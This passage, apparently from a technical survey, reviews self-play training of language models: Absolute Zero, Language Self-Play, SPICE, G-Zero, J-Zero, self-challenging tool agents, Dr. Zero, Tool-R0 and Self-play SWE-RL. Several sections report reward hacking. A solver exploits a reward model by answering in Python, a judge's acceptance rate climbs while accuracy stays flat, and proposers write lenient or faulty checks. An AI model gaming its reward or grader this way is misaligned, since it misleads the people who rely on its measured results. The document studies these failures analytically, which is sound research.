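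The paper also claims that a strict gate is sufficient for stability under every reward it tested. Experiments on human-written problems give reason to doubt that this stability lasts. Shafayat and colleagues used about 17,400 competition problems, all with definite answers, so a validity gate would have had little to remove. Accuracy still peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. In a study by He and colleagues, which used the same collection with a smaller model, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps even with settings tuned for stability.

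The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* may have been too short to show this. At eight prompts a step, the solver received at most 5,600 prompts in 700 steps. Shafayat and colleagues used sixteen a step, so their solver had received 6,400 by its earliest peak. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was also ten times weaker in their runs.

However, the gated pool almost stops growing, which may protect it. Late in the strict run, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, or about one of the 128 written at each step, because few were suitably difficult for the solver. The solver mostly replayed old tasks. Results from He and colleagues suggest that a small, fixed set of problems is safer, but it also limits learning. In the best Python run, progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440.

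Changing the reward can also prevent collapse without changing the tasks. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the frozen starting model instead of the current one, which made training much more stable with similar accuracy. Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers, which prevented collapse on a set of 500 mathematics problems but lowered accuracy on single attempts. *Survive or Collapse* tried neither method. It found that no reward is enough without a gate, but it tested only two solver rewards and two proposer rewards.

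Wilson and colleagues help explain why agreement did nearly as well as true outputs once the gate was on. Using the same Qwen3-4B-Base model and the same responses, they compared weight updates based on majority votes with updates based on correct answers. After correction for sampling noise, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction, because wrong votes on different problems pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. Training on correct answers still gave better results in the end. If this carries over to self-play, the gate may work by keeping out tasks whose errors all push the weights in the same direction.

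A validity gate also can't measure whether a task is worth doing. In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving system, the proposer's tasks degenerated even with a perfect proof checker.

### What Chae and colleagues measured

Chae and colleagues used Absolute Zero's code to train 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 coder models, keeping the gate on and checking the solver against true outputs throughout. This combination scored highest on Python in *Survive or Collapse*, and training did not collapse here either. The "entropy collapse" they report means that the model's outputs became less varied, which can happen while accuracy rises. The proposer's outputs stayed more varied than the solver's.

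Both papers suggest that the details of the proposer's reward matter little while the gate is on. Moving the target solve rate to 50% had little effect in Chae and colleagues' runs, and in *Survive or Collapse* the gated agreement solver reached 0.67 whether the proposer's reward used true outputs or its own claims. Chae and colleagues still call the proposer the critical component. Their evidence is that its tasks became harder over time, which doesn't show that the harder tasks caused the improvement.

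They also measured the share of a model's parameters that self-play left unchanged, which was about 46% for the 7B model. Ordinary reinforcement learning left more unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left fewer.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether self-play teaches a model to solve anything new. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on coding and competition mathematics. The trained models scored higher than the untrained ones when k was small and slightly lower when k was large, though the difference at large k was not statistically significant. Self-play seems mainly to have made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach with enough attempts.

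Chae and colleagues back this up with a proof that self-play cannot produce an answer that has zero probability under the starting model. The policy gradient only reweights answers that the model samples, and an answer with zero probability is never sampled. Because language models give almost any text some tiny probability, Chae and colleagues also give a version of the result in which very unlikely answers stay very unlikely.

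Both versions treat each question separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, the gradient from a question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. In their runs, the majority answer to held-out problems changed from wrong to correct about three times as often as it would from resampling alone. Practice on one task can therefore make a correct answer to another more likely, even if the model has never sampled that answer. The pass@k results are better evidence of a limit than the proof, but they come from two small models.

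## Language Self-Play and SPICE: opposed rewards outside coding

A Python interpreter cannot grade an essay or a travel plan. In autumn 2025, two teams at Meta extended self-play beyond code, each with a different replacement for the interpreter. Language Self-Play uses a separate model to score the solver's replies. In SPICE, the proposer takes each question and its answer from a document that the solver cannot see.

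### Rewards that sum to zero

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in both roles. The proposer writes an instruction and the solver writes several replies to it. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, gives each reply a score R. If V is the average score of the replies to one instruction, the rewards are:

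- solver's reward for a reply = R
- proposer's reward for the instruction = −V

The solver earns V on average, so the two roles' rewards sum to zero on every instruction. As in *SPIRAL*, the model can still learn from these rewards because the training code applies each one only to the text of the role that earned it. Kuba and colleagues call this version LSP-Zero.

Suppose the replies to instruction A score 3 and 5, and the replies to instruction B score −1 and 1. The averages are 4 and 0, with an overall average of 2. The proposer's advantage is therefore −2 for A and +2 for B, which makes instructions like B more likely. The solver's baseline is the average for the same instruction, so the better reply to each one has an advantage of +1. The code then multiplies the proposer's loss by a coefficient, adds the solver's loss, and updates the shared parameters in one step. Unlike λ in Absolute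 Zero, this coefficient changes the balance between the roles, because it multiplies the loss after the advantages have been computed.

Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, −V does not drop for hopeless tasks, so the proposer's reward keeps rising as the replies get worse. The main restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Kuba and colleagues say keeps the proposer from writing meaningless strings. The tasks in their published examples still become close to impossible. After 500 iterations the proposer asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 it asked for a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500 for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver called the last two close to impossible but attempted both.

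### A quality score that both roles share

Some runs eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver often learned to exploit the reward model by answering most instructions in Python, even where code was no help. The proposer loses reward when the solver's scores are inflated, so it had an incentive to find instructions on which Python answers scored badly, but this evidently didn't stop the solver from using Python.

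The full method, LSP, adds a quality score Q to both rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the instruction and the reply, and gives one point for each of seven criteria. Two concern the instruction, such as whether it is clear and specific. The other five concern the reply, such as whether it is well organized and whether the user will probably like its style. The rewards become:

- solver's reward for a reply = R + Q
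- proposer's reward for the instruction = −V + average Q

The two roles' average rewards now sum to twice the average Q. A higher score from the reward model still raises the solver's reward and lowers the proposer's, but both gain from a clear instruction with a good reply. For example, an incoherent instruction that lowers V by 3 points and the average Q by 4 lowers the proposer's reward by 1 point.

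The proposer's reward is still not a clean measure of difficulty, because it is highest when the frozen model rates the replies well and the reward model rates them badly. If the two models always gave a reply the same rating, the ratings would cancel, leaving only the points for a clear instruction. So the proposer may learn to write tasks whose replies the two models rate differently, whether or not the tasks are hard.

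Sharing the quality score Q also removes a check, because both roles benefit when the frozen model overrates a style. The seven criteria do not include factual accuracy. In the submarine example, the solver wrote that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times.

Kuba and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4o compared each reply with the starting model's. Ties count separately, and the paper assumes that the starting model would win, tie and lose equally often against itself, so a win rate above 33% counts as an improvement.

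| Training method | Win rate, starting from the original model | Win rate, starting from the GRPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on an existing instruction dataset | 40.9% | |
| LSP-Zero | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| LSP | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play without any instructions from people did about as well as ordinary training on a dataset. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences in the first column are too small to rank the three methods. The best evidence for the quality score is the 3.1-point gap in the second column, which is suggestive at most. The largest gain there was on Vicuna, a subset of 80 conversational instructions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, or 14 more wins. Performance fell on Koala, which contains typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the proposer's instructions were too orderly to prepare the solver for those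 queries.

The choice of reward model may matter as much as the quality score. Under the OpenAssistant reward model, higher rewards did not lead to better AlpacaEval results for any method. The published comparison used Skywork-Reward-V2 instead, and with it even LSP-Zero improved on the original model. Kuba and colleagues report that with the quality score they could train "effectively, indefinitely", but they show no long runs. A later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* adds mathematics and coding benchmarks and again finds that self-play alone improves the model.

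### Questions with a documented answer

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses one set of weights for both roles, but gives the proposer a passage from one of 20,000 web documents. The proposer writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. The question is either multiple choice, with four options, or open-ended, with a number, an expression or a short string as its answer. The solver sees only the question. A program compares the solver's final answer with the proposer's, so a persuasive style does not increase the solver's reward.

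The solver earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a valid question with solve rate s over eight attempts, the proposer earns:

reward = exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The quantity s(1 − s) is the variance of the solver's results, which is highest, at 0.25, when half of the attempts succeed. An invalid question gets a reward of −0.1. The table compares this reward rule with Absolute Zero's and with what LSP-Zero's rule would give if its scores were also 1 or 0.

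| Correct out of 8 | LSP-Zero's rule | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 7 | −0.875 | 0.125 | 0.37 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | 0.04 |

Under LSP-Zero's rule, every extra success by the solver lowers the proposer's reward. In SPICE, this is only true above a solve rate of 50%. Below that, extra successes raise the proposer's reward, so making a very hard question easier benefits both roles. SPICE does not reward the proposer for failure itself, since a question that the solver gets right in seven of eight attempts earns the same reward as one it gets right in one of eight.

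For each role, the algorithm computes advantages by subtracting the group's average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does. If four proposals earn 1.00, 0.82, 0.04 and −0.10, the average is 0.44 and the advantages are +0.56, +0.38, −0.40 and −0.54. Small differences in reward therefore produce small differences in advantage, unlike in Absolute Zero.

The proposer and solver share weights, but only the proposer sees the document, so it can look up an answer that the solver has to work out or remember. The documents are also chosen at random, so the proposer can't settle on one narrow topic. But the validity check covers only the format, and nothing confirms that the proposer's answer is in the passage or follows from it. If the proposer's answer is wrong and the solver reliably gives the right one, the solve rate is zero and the reward discourages the question. This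 protection is weaker for multiple choice, because a solver that guesses at random among four options succeeds 25% of the time. The formula then gives the proposer an average reward of 0.68, so a question that nobody could answer can still receive a high reward.

In one published example, the proposer wrote two questions from the same passage about the scale of the solar system. At step 50, it asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. At step 480, it described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, gave both diameters and the moon's distance, and asked how far away the star is. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million kilometres. An early solver guessed that stars are "maybe 1000 times farther" and chose the wrong option, while a later one used the ratio and answered correctly.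 The second question is harder, but the correct option is the Earth's actual distance from the Sun, so a solver could also pick it from memory.

### What the documents and the trained proposer add

Liu and colleagues averaged scores across eleven benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. They ran the other self-play methods themselves. In another comparison, they trained only the solver, while a fixed, much larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, wrote questions from the same documents.

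| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed larger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat the larger proposer by 1.9 to 4.2 points, which suggests that adapting questions to the solver matters more than the proposer's strength. Liu and colleagues also froze SPICE's own proposer, and the solver improved more slowly and gained less, though they show this only as a curve.

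To see how each role changed, the researchers tested later versions of one role against a version of the other fixed at step 200 of training. The fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer's questions got harder. On the fixed proposer's questions, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers.

The 4B model scored 40.7 without documents and 43.9 with them, although the main results give 44.9 for the full system. The choice of documents also affected what the model learned. Training with only mathematical documents gave 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while training with only general documents gave 44.4 and 37.0.

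SPICE scored 43.6 when Liu and colleagues gave its proposer R-Zero's reward, which also peaks at a 50% solve rate. It scored 41.4 with a reward that only ruled out solve rates of 0% and 100%. They list 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, but all eleven benchmark scores in that row of their table are identical to those of the original Absolute Zero system, which trains on code, so the row probably doesn't show how Absolute Zero's reward would perform with documents.

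Of SPICE's 44 individual benchmark scores, 19 equal the best score among the alternatives to the decimal place. Some ties are likely on small tests, but this is many more than separate training runs should produce, and the paper does not explain them. The size of SPICE's advantage therefore needs independent confirmation. *WIST*, a later paper, reports that its system, which gathers material from the open web instead of a prepared collection, typically outperforms self-play on a fixed corpus.

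### G-Zero and J-Zero: replacing the outside judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge altogether. Their proposer, which has its own weights, writes a request and a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the code measures how much less likely that same answer becomes once the hint is in the prompt:

δ = average over tokens of [log probability without the hint − log probability with it]

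If the hint lowers every token's probability from 0.50 to 0.45, δ is about 0.11. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for hints over 200 characters and for repeated requests. The solver then answers again with the hint. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers, teaches the solver to prefer this hinted answer even when it doesn't see the hint.

The reasoning is that a hint changes little if the request is easy or the hint is empty. But δ is high for any large change, whether or not the hint improves the answer. A hint to reply in French would earn a high reward by making an English answer very unlikely, and a hint that gives away the answer could also earn one. Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ before training the solver, although the proposer still earns reward for them. After two rounds, the average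 over seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while R-Zero lowered both averages.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, kept a judge but retrained it as the other roles improved. The proposer earns 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's replies, less a penalty for repetition. The judge starts as an existing reward model and learns from pairs of answers in which the way they were produced decides which one counts as better:

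- The solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer that combines the solver's solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than its direct answer.

These labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, so they don't just confirm its existing preferences, but they can still be wrong. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the answer labeled better in 88% of the solver–proposer pairs at first and about 66% later. For the subtask pairs, it did so in only 21% in the first iteration but 70–80% later. The solver–proposer pairs also require separate weights for the two roles, because a single model playing both would have no weaker partner for comparison.

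Over ten iterations, the 4B model's average rose from 44.91 to 54.38 on tasks with checkable answers, and from 9.58 to 20.81 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, the averages reached 52.72 and 16.37, so retraining the judge added 1.66 points on checkable tasks and 4.44 on open-ended ones.

### Can the other roles exploit the judge?

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that they can. It trained a 4B model on its answers to school mathematics problems, using a model judge that had no reference answers. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Replacing the judge's verdict with an exact check of the answer, with the same algorithm and data, removed the inflation and raised accuracy slightly. The base accuracy is very low for a model of this size, so the judge may have had unusually many wrong answers to wrongly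 accept. Adding more judges would not have solved the problem. After one round, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that every judge had previously rejected.

Letting the same model also act as judge adds another risk, because training could make its scoring more lenient. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), one language model proposes questions, answers them and scores both, without reference answers. The judge is rewarded only for writing its score in a format that the training code can read, so training doesn't directly encourage generous scores, but it doesn't penalize wrong ones either. Because the roles share weights, updates to the solver or proposer could make the judge more lenient, and the judge's reward wouldn't correct the change.

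A frozen scorer, such as the one in LSP or the one Bailey and colleagues use for proposed theorems, can't drift in this way, but training can keep teaching the other roles to exploit its fixed weaknesses. J-Zero's judge became less vulnerable to one such weakness, with its accuracy rising from 85.1% to 89.9% on test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Chu and colleagues note that a judge's remaining preference for polish is "directly exploitable", because training can reinforce a fluent but flawed answer. Their open-ended benchmarks also use language models as judges, so preferences that the judges share could explain some of the gains there, though not the gains on tasks with checkable answers.

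## Self-challenging agents: the proposer also writes the test

An agent that handles returns for an online shop uses tools to read and change a database. Code can check whether the agent made the right change, but each task needs its own check, which people usually write. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes the check along with the task.

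### One task in four parts

Both roles start as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The proposer first explores the environment with the solver's tools, for instance by looking up a customer's orders. It then writes a task in a format called Code-as-Task. One published example has these parts:

1. **Instruction:** return the Smart Thermostat with a given item number, with the refund going to a given PayPal account.
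2. **Checking function:** a short Python function that looks up the order once the solver has finished. It returns true only if the order's status is "return requested", the return covers exactly one item, and the item number and PayPal account match.
3. **Example solution:** code that makes this return.
4. **Failure cases:** near misses that should not pass, such as returning an item whose number differs in the last digit.

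A program resets the database and runs all the code. It accepts the task only if the example solution passes the checking function and the failure cases don't. Otherwise it sends the error back to the proposer, which can revise the task.

The thermostat task met all these conditions, but the solver could not complete it. The shop's agent has to identify customers before opening their accounts, and the instruction contains no name or email address. The example solution works anyway because it uses the order number that the proposer found while exploring.

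### What each part filters out

Zhou and colleagues added the parts one at a time for the shop environment. For each version, one of the researchers read 50 of the solver's attempts and compared each outcome with the instruction.

When the proposer wrote only an instruction and a checking function, 47.7% of proposals passed the filter, which just required the function to run. Many of these tasks were impossible, such as one about an order that didn't exist. Requiring a working example solution removed most impossible tasks and cut the pass rate to 9.5%.

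However, it also made lenient checking functions more common among the remaining tasks, because a lenient function is more likely to accept whatever solution the proposer writes. In one task, the customer wants to swap a steel water bottle for a glass one, but the function checks only whether the order has changed, so swapping the wrong item would also pass. Failure cases catch this, because a task is disqualified if its function accepts a wrong swap. Only 5.2% of proposals passed the full filter, and none of the 50 attempts earned a reward without fulfilling the instruction. With a sample this small, the true rate of undeserved rewards could still be as high as about 6%.

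Incomplete instructions are the main remaining flaw. The filter runs the code but doesn't check whether the instruction gives the solver enough information to act on. This does limited harm in the main experiments, because the solver trains only on its successful attempts. An impossible task produces none, so it only wastes computing time.

### No reward from the solver's results

The proposer is a fixed copy of the 8B model and receives no training signal from the solver. The error messages help it revise a task but don't change its weights. The method trains only the solver, although *Tool-R0*, a later system described below, presents it as training only the proposer.

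The proposer here isn't rewarded for difficulty, so the solver's results don't affect which tasks it writes, and the tasks don't get harder as the solver improves. But the proposer also gets no reward for writing a misleading test, so faulty tests come only from its mistakes.

### Results on tool use

Zhou and colleagues mainly compared their method with Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier method in which the proposer writes instructions without exploring and the model judges its own success. They trained a separate model for each of four environments, two from the M³ToolEval benchmark and two from Tau-Bench. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed in a single attempt.

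| Environment | Before training | PAE | Self-challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 |
| Online shop | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Airline | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 |

The average nearly doubled, but web browsing accounts for over 60% of the gain. Human-written tests can also be too lenient. The airline scores exclude 40% of the original test tasks because an agent could pass those by doing nothing.

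In another experiment, a 70B model attempted the tasks and the 8B model learned to imitate all its attempts, including failures. This training does not use the checking functions, and the method's lead over PAE shrank from 10.6 points to 2.1. The checks therefore probably explain much of the method's advantage, although PAE's vague instructions may also hurt weaker solvers more than stronger ones.

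Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts worked better than imitating stored successes, reaching 43.2% on calculation. But it was less stable, and a poorly tuned GRPO run fell to 0%. Writing more tasks helped more than making more attempts at each one. With only 200 tasks, extra attempts raised scores on the training tasks but slightly lowered them on the test. Training on 800 tasks that the researchers helped write and check worked better than training on 800 of the proposer's own.

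### Dr. Zero: training the proposer of search questions

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trains both roles, using separate weights that start from the same model. The proposer receives a Wikipedia passage and a number of hops, meaning how many facts must be chained together to reach the answer. For a three-hop question, it makes two searches, the second building on the first, and then writes a question and its answer. The solver sees only the question and runs its own searches. Its answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the proposer's.

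If k of n attempts are correct, the proposer earns:

difficulty reward = (n − k) / (n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

With the five attempts used here, the difficulty reward is 1 when one answer is correct and 0.25 when four are. Correct formatting can add as much as 0.5. For n attempts, the expected difficulty reward is n/(n − 1) times Absolute Zero's, so it has the same shape. With five attempts, it peaks at a true success probability of 33%.

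Yue and colleagues also tried a reward that peaks at 50%. After one round, the 3B model's average accuracy was 29.5% with this reward and 30.4% with the standard one. But the whole difference comes from Bamboogle, a test of just 125 questions, on which the model got nine fewer right.

Calculating these rewards takes a lot of computation because every attempt involves several searches. Standard GRPO would compare several questions written from the same prompt, so four questions with four attempts at each would require 20 runs per prompt. Yue and colleagues' hop-grouped relative policy optimization (HRPO) needs only six, one to write a question and five to attempt it. It compares each question's reward with those of other questions in the batch that have the same number of hops. Like Absolute Zero's separate baselines, this avoids penalizing a question just because the prompt asked for a type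 that usually earns less.

HRPO cut the time for a round of proposer training from 10.6 hours to 4.2. Its average accuracy was about the same as GRPO's (32.6% against 32.0%), though GRPO did better on three of the four multi-hop benchmarks.

The 3B model scored 32.6%, nearly the same as the 32.7% of Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-written questions. The 7B model reached 37.2% after the second round, against 38.4% for Search-R1, then fell to 36.0% after a third. Access to search explains much of the improvement over the bare models, since an untrained 3B model scored 27.0% when given search results with each question. None of the ablations leaves the proposer untrained, so they don't show how much the proposer's reward contributes.

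### Tool-R0: separate weights or shared ones

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did test an untrained proposer. The proposer invents a user's request, a menu of tools, and the correct tool call. The tools exist only as descriptions, so no call runs. An attempt counts towards the solve rate only if it matches the proposer's call. A program checks that the proposer's call uses a tool on the menu and includes all required arguments, and that the values appear in the request. These checks catch invented values but not every wrong call. If the user asks to fly from Oslo to Rome and the proposer's call swaps the two cities, it still passes.

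The proposer earns the full difficulty reward of 1 for any solve rate from 25% to 75%. Outside that range the reward falls smoothly, except that it is 0 if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, it is 0.58 for one or seven successes and 0.11 for eight successes. The solver also rates how well the request and the tool call fit together, and this rating adds at most 1 to the proposer's reward. Before the solver is trained, a filter discards tasks on which the solver's answers don't consistently agree with the proposer's.

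The ablations use a 1.5B model and average its accuracy over five tool-use benchmarks:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.85 |
| Full system, separate weights | 47.84 |
| Difficulty reward with sharp cutoffs | 44.10 |
| No difficulty reward | 43.54 |
| Untrained proposer | 41.65 |
| Shared weights | 30.42 |

The untrained proposer still produced almost three-quarters of the gain, but sharing weights left only a quarter of it. In R-Zero, sharing weights lowered the score by less than four points in any round.

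Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that updates for one role interfere with the other, but they don't measure this. The training schedule may also matter. Tool-R0 trains each role for 50 steps at a time, so with shared weights, a block of proposer training could undo some of what the solver has just learned. Absolute Zero, by contrast, updates both roles at every step. Tool-R0 gives no error estimates from repeated runs, although a difference of 17 points is unlikely to be noise.

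The full system also beat training on the best of four curated datasets, which gave 46.06%. The margin is smaller than the reported average of 47.84% suggests, because the five benchmark scores listed for Tool-R0 average 47.3%. Larger models gained less, with a 3B model from the same family rising from 43.97% to 48.50%.

Some later search agents, such as *SearchMaster* (2026), still train one model as both proposer and solver. *SearchMaster* bases the proposer's reward on how many steps the solver's successful attempts take, and it computes advantages separately for each role. For each source document, it trains the solver on attempts at only one question, so that the solver's many attempts don't dominate the update.

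### Agreement with the proposer's test

In Absolute Zero, the interpreter computes the correct output, so the proposer can't get it wrong. When the proposer writes the test, the solve rate measures how often the solver agrees with that test. Let q be the share of attempts that really fulfil the task, a the chance that the test accepts a wrong attempt, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. Then:

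measured solve rate = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

A difficulty reward can therefore favour a bad test on an easy task. One of Dr. Zero's published questions asks where the businessman Robert Holmes à Court took his degree, and its stored answer is "Massey University". Suppose the solver always knows the answer but writes only "Massey" half the time. Under exact matching, the measured solve rate is 50%, and the proposer receives an average difficulty reward of 0.59. If the test accepted both forms, the solve rate would be 100% and the reward would be zero. Training with exact matching then favours questions like this one, and the solver learns which form of a name to write instead of how to search.

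The proposer's answer can also be wrong. In another published example, the question is which other Melbourne player appeared in both the 1988 and 2000 Australian football grand finals. The proposer's answer is Robert Harvey, but he spent his whole career at a different club, St Kilda, so good research can only lead to a different answer. If one attempt in five happens to name Harvey anyway, the proposer still gets the maximum difficulty reward, and a similar chance match in training would reinforce the wrong answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. In principle, a proposer could even write tests that pass at random, as in Wei and colleagues' hypothetical case.

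Tool-R0's agreement filter removes some wrong answers, but both roles start from the same model and may make the same mistakes. An example solution has a similar weakness, because the same model wrote the test and the solution.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well newer models write checking functions. Nineteen models wrote functions for 222 existing tasks, and the study tested these functions on almost 5,000 right and wrong solutions. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the right ones. All the other models were also better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. A proposer might do better, since it can choose tasks that are easy to check.

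In an analysis of nine models, 88–96% of the wrong rejections came from functions that rejected every solution tested. Code-as-Task would catch these functions because its example solution has to pass. It would miss a function that accepts only the proposer's own approach. Yin and colleagues found this problem in a software repair task, where the model tested its function on a fix in one file and did not detect that the function rejected valid fixes in another. Failure cases can't reveal this fault because they only show whether a function is too lenient. Under GRPO, an overly strict test also makes the model less likely to produce valid but unexpected solutions.

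A different proposer reward might discourage faulty tests. In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), one model writes software repair tasks and their tests. It gets a higher reward when training the solver on a task would move the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a separate set of validation tasks. Training on a task with a wrong test would often move the weights in a different direction, which would lower the proposer's reward, as long as the validation tests are sound.

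In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer carries out its own task, and the resulting state of the environment serves as the test in place of a written one. The solver succeeds if it produces the same changes, apart from differences that don't matter, such as which of two identical apples it moved. The task is guaranteed to be possible because the proposer has already done it, as with Alice's tasks in asymmetric self-play. But if the instruction is vague, the solver can still fail because it didn't guess a choice that the proposer made but didn't mention.

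The proposer's difficulty reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and the proposer earns bonuses for using varied actions and for marking intermediate steps. A solver that fails a task still earns partial credit for the steps it completes. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, a 30B model trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 51.9% for the self-challenging method, which leaves the proposer untrained, and 62.7% for training on human-written tasks. Without the intermediate steps, it completed only 45.8%. Training the proposer on the solve rate was therefore not enough to beat the self-challenging method, and the advantage seems to depend on the intermediate steps.

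## Self-play SWE-RL: one model plants bugs and repairs them

Software projects usually come with tests that people wrote, so a proposer can create a repair task by breaking code that those tests cover. This gives it less freedom to write a faulty test than the proposers in the last section had. Wei and colleagues, from Meta and two American universities, released a system of this kind, Self-play SWE-RL, in December 2025. One 32-billion-parameter model plays both roles with shared weights, running commands and editing files in copies of real code repositories. The system starts with source code and installed dependencies but no bug reports, and the proposer has to work out how to run the tests.

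### The bug package

The proposer explores a repository, picks a set of tests and breaks the code that they cover. It then submits five files:

1. a change to the code that introduces the bug
2. a change to the tests that deletes or weakens some of those that would catch the bug
3. a list of the test files to use for grading
4. a script that runs these tests
5. a short program that reads the script's output and lists which tests passed

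Weakening the tests imitates real bugs, which often survive because no test catches them. It also defines the repair task. The solver starts with the broken code and the weakened tests, and its prompt shows the weakening in reverse, including the test lines that the repair has to satisfy. In one published example, from the forecasting library Prophet, the original test fits a model using an earlier model's parameters as a starting point, and the weakened test omits that starting point. The prompt shows the line that puts it back, and the solver has to make the code pass the restored test.

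The solver gets no natural-language description of the bug. Before the solver starts, the system deletes the repository's version history, which would still contain the original code. Before grading, it restores the original test files, so the solver can't pass by editing them.

The proposer receives one of two prompts at random, either to delete whole files or large blocks of code, or to search the version history for earlier fixes and undo them.

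### Checking a bug

A program tests each package by running it. These are the main requirements:

- The original code passes a minimum number of the chosen tests.
- The bug changes a minimum number of code files and makes a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- Weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug.

For the last requirement, the program restores the changed files one at a time while leaving the others broken. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. This stops the proposer from padding a bug with edits that no test detects. It also excludes some legitimate bugs. If the proposer breaks two files and every failing test depends on both, restoring either file alone makes no test pass, so the program rejects the package.

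The checks confirm that the bug exists and that the tests can detect it, but not that it resembles a bug a programmer would write.

### Failed repairs become new bugs

Repairing deleted code is narrow practice because the solver mostly has to rewrite the missing part. Wei and colleagues therefore reuse failed repairs. The system applies a failed repair to the broken code and gives the result to the solver as a new task, called a higher-order bug. For example, a solver might rebuild a deleted date parser but mishandle leap years. The next attempt then starts from a parser that almost works, so the solver practices finding the kind of mistake it makes itself.

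Self-play SWE-RL reuses failed repairs as new bugs for only one round, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs. The solver earns no reward when its failed repair becomes a useful bug, so the reuse gives it no incentive to fail. None of the published ablations removes these bugs, so it is unclear how much they help.

### Two opposed rewards

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s over, typically, eight attempts:

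- −1 if the package fails a check
- −0.8 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

For valid tasks, this reward equals the one Zhao and colleagues used in Absolute Zero multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the target solve rate is the same 26%.

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
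| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The two roles' incentives conflict once one attempt has succeeded. Each further success, up to the seventh, raises the solver's average reward by 0.25 and lowers the proposer's reward by 0.225. Wei and colleagues expect this conflict to keep the bugs near the limit of what the solver can repair.

The new scale makes validity count for less. In Absolute Zero, an invalid task earns 1 point less than a valid but useless one, and that gap is larger than the range of rewards for valid tasks. Here the gap is only 0.2 points, while rewards for valid bugs span almost 1.6. The proposer therefore loses little by risking an invalid package to get a hard bug.

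### Results in 2025

Over 150 training steps, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues checked by people, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Both benchmarks describe the problem in words, which self-play never did, so the gains had to come from practice at making tests pass.

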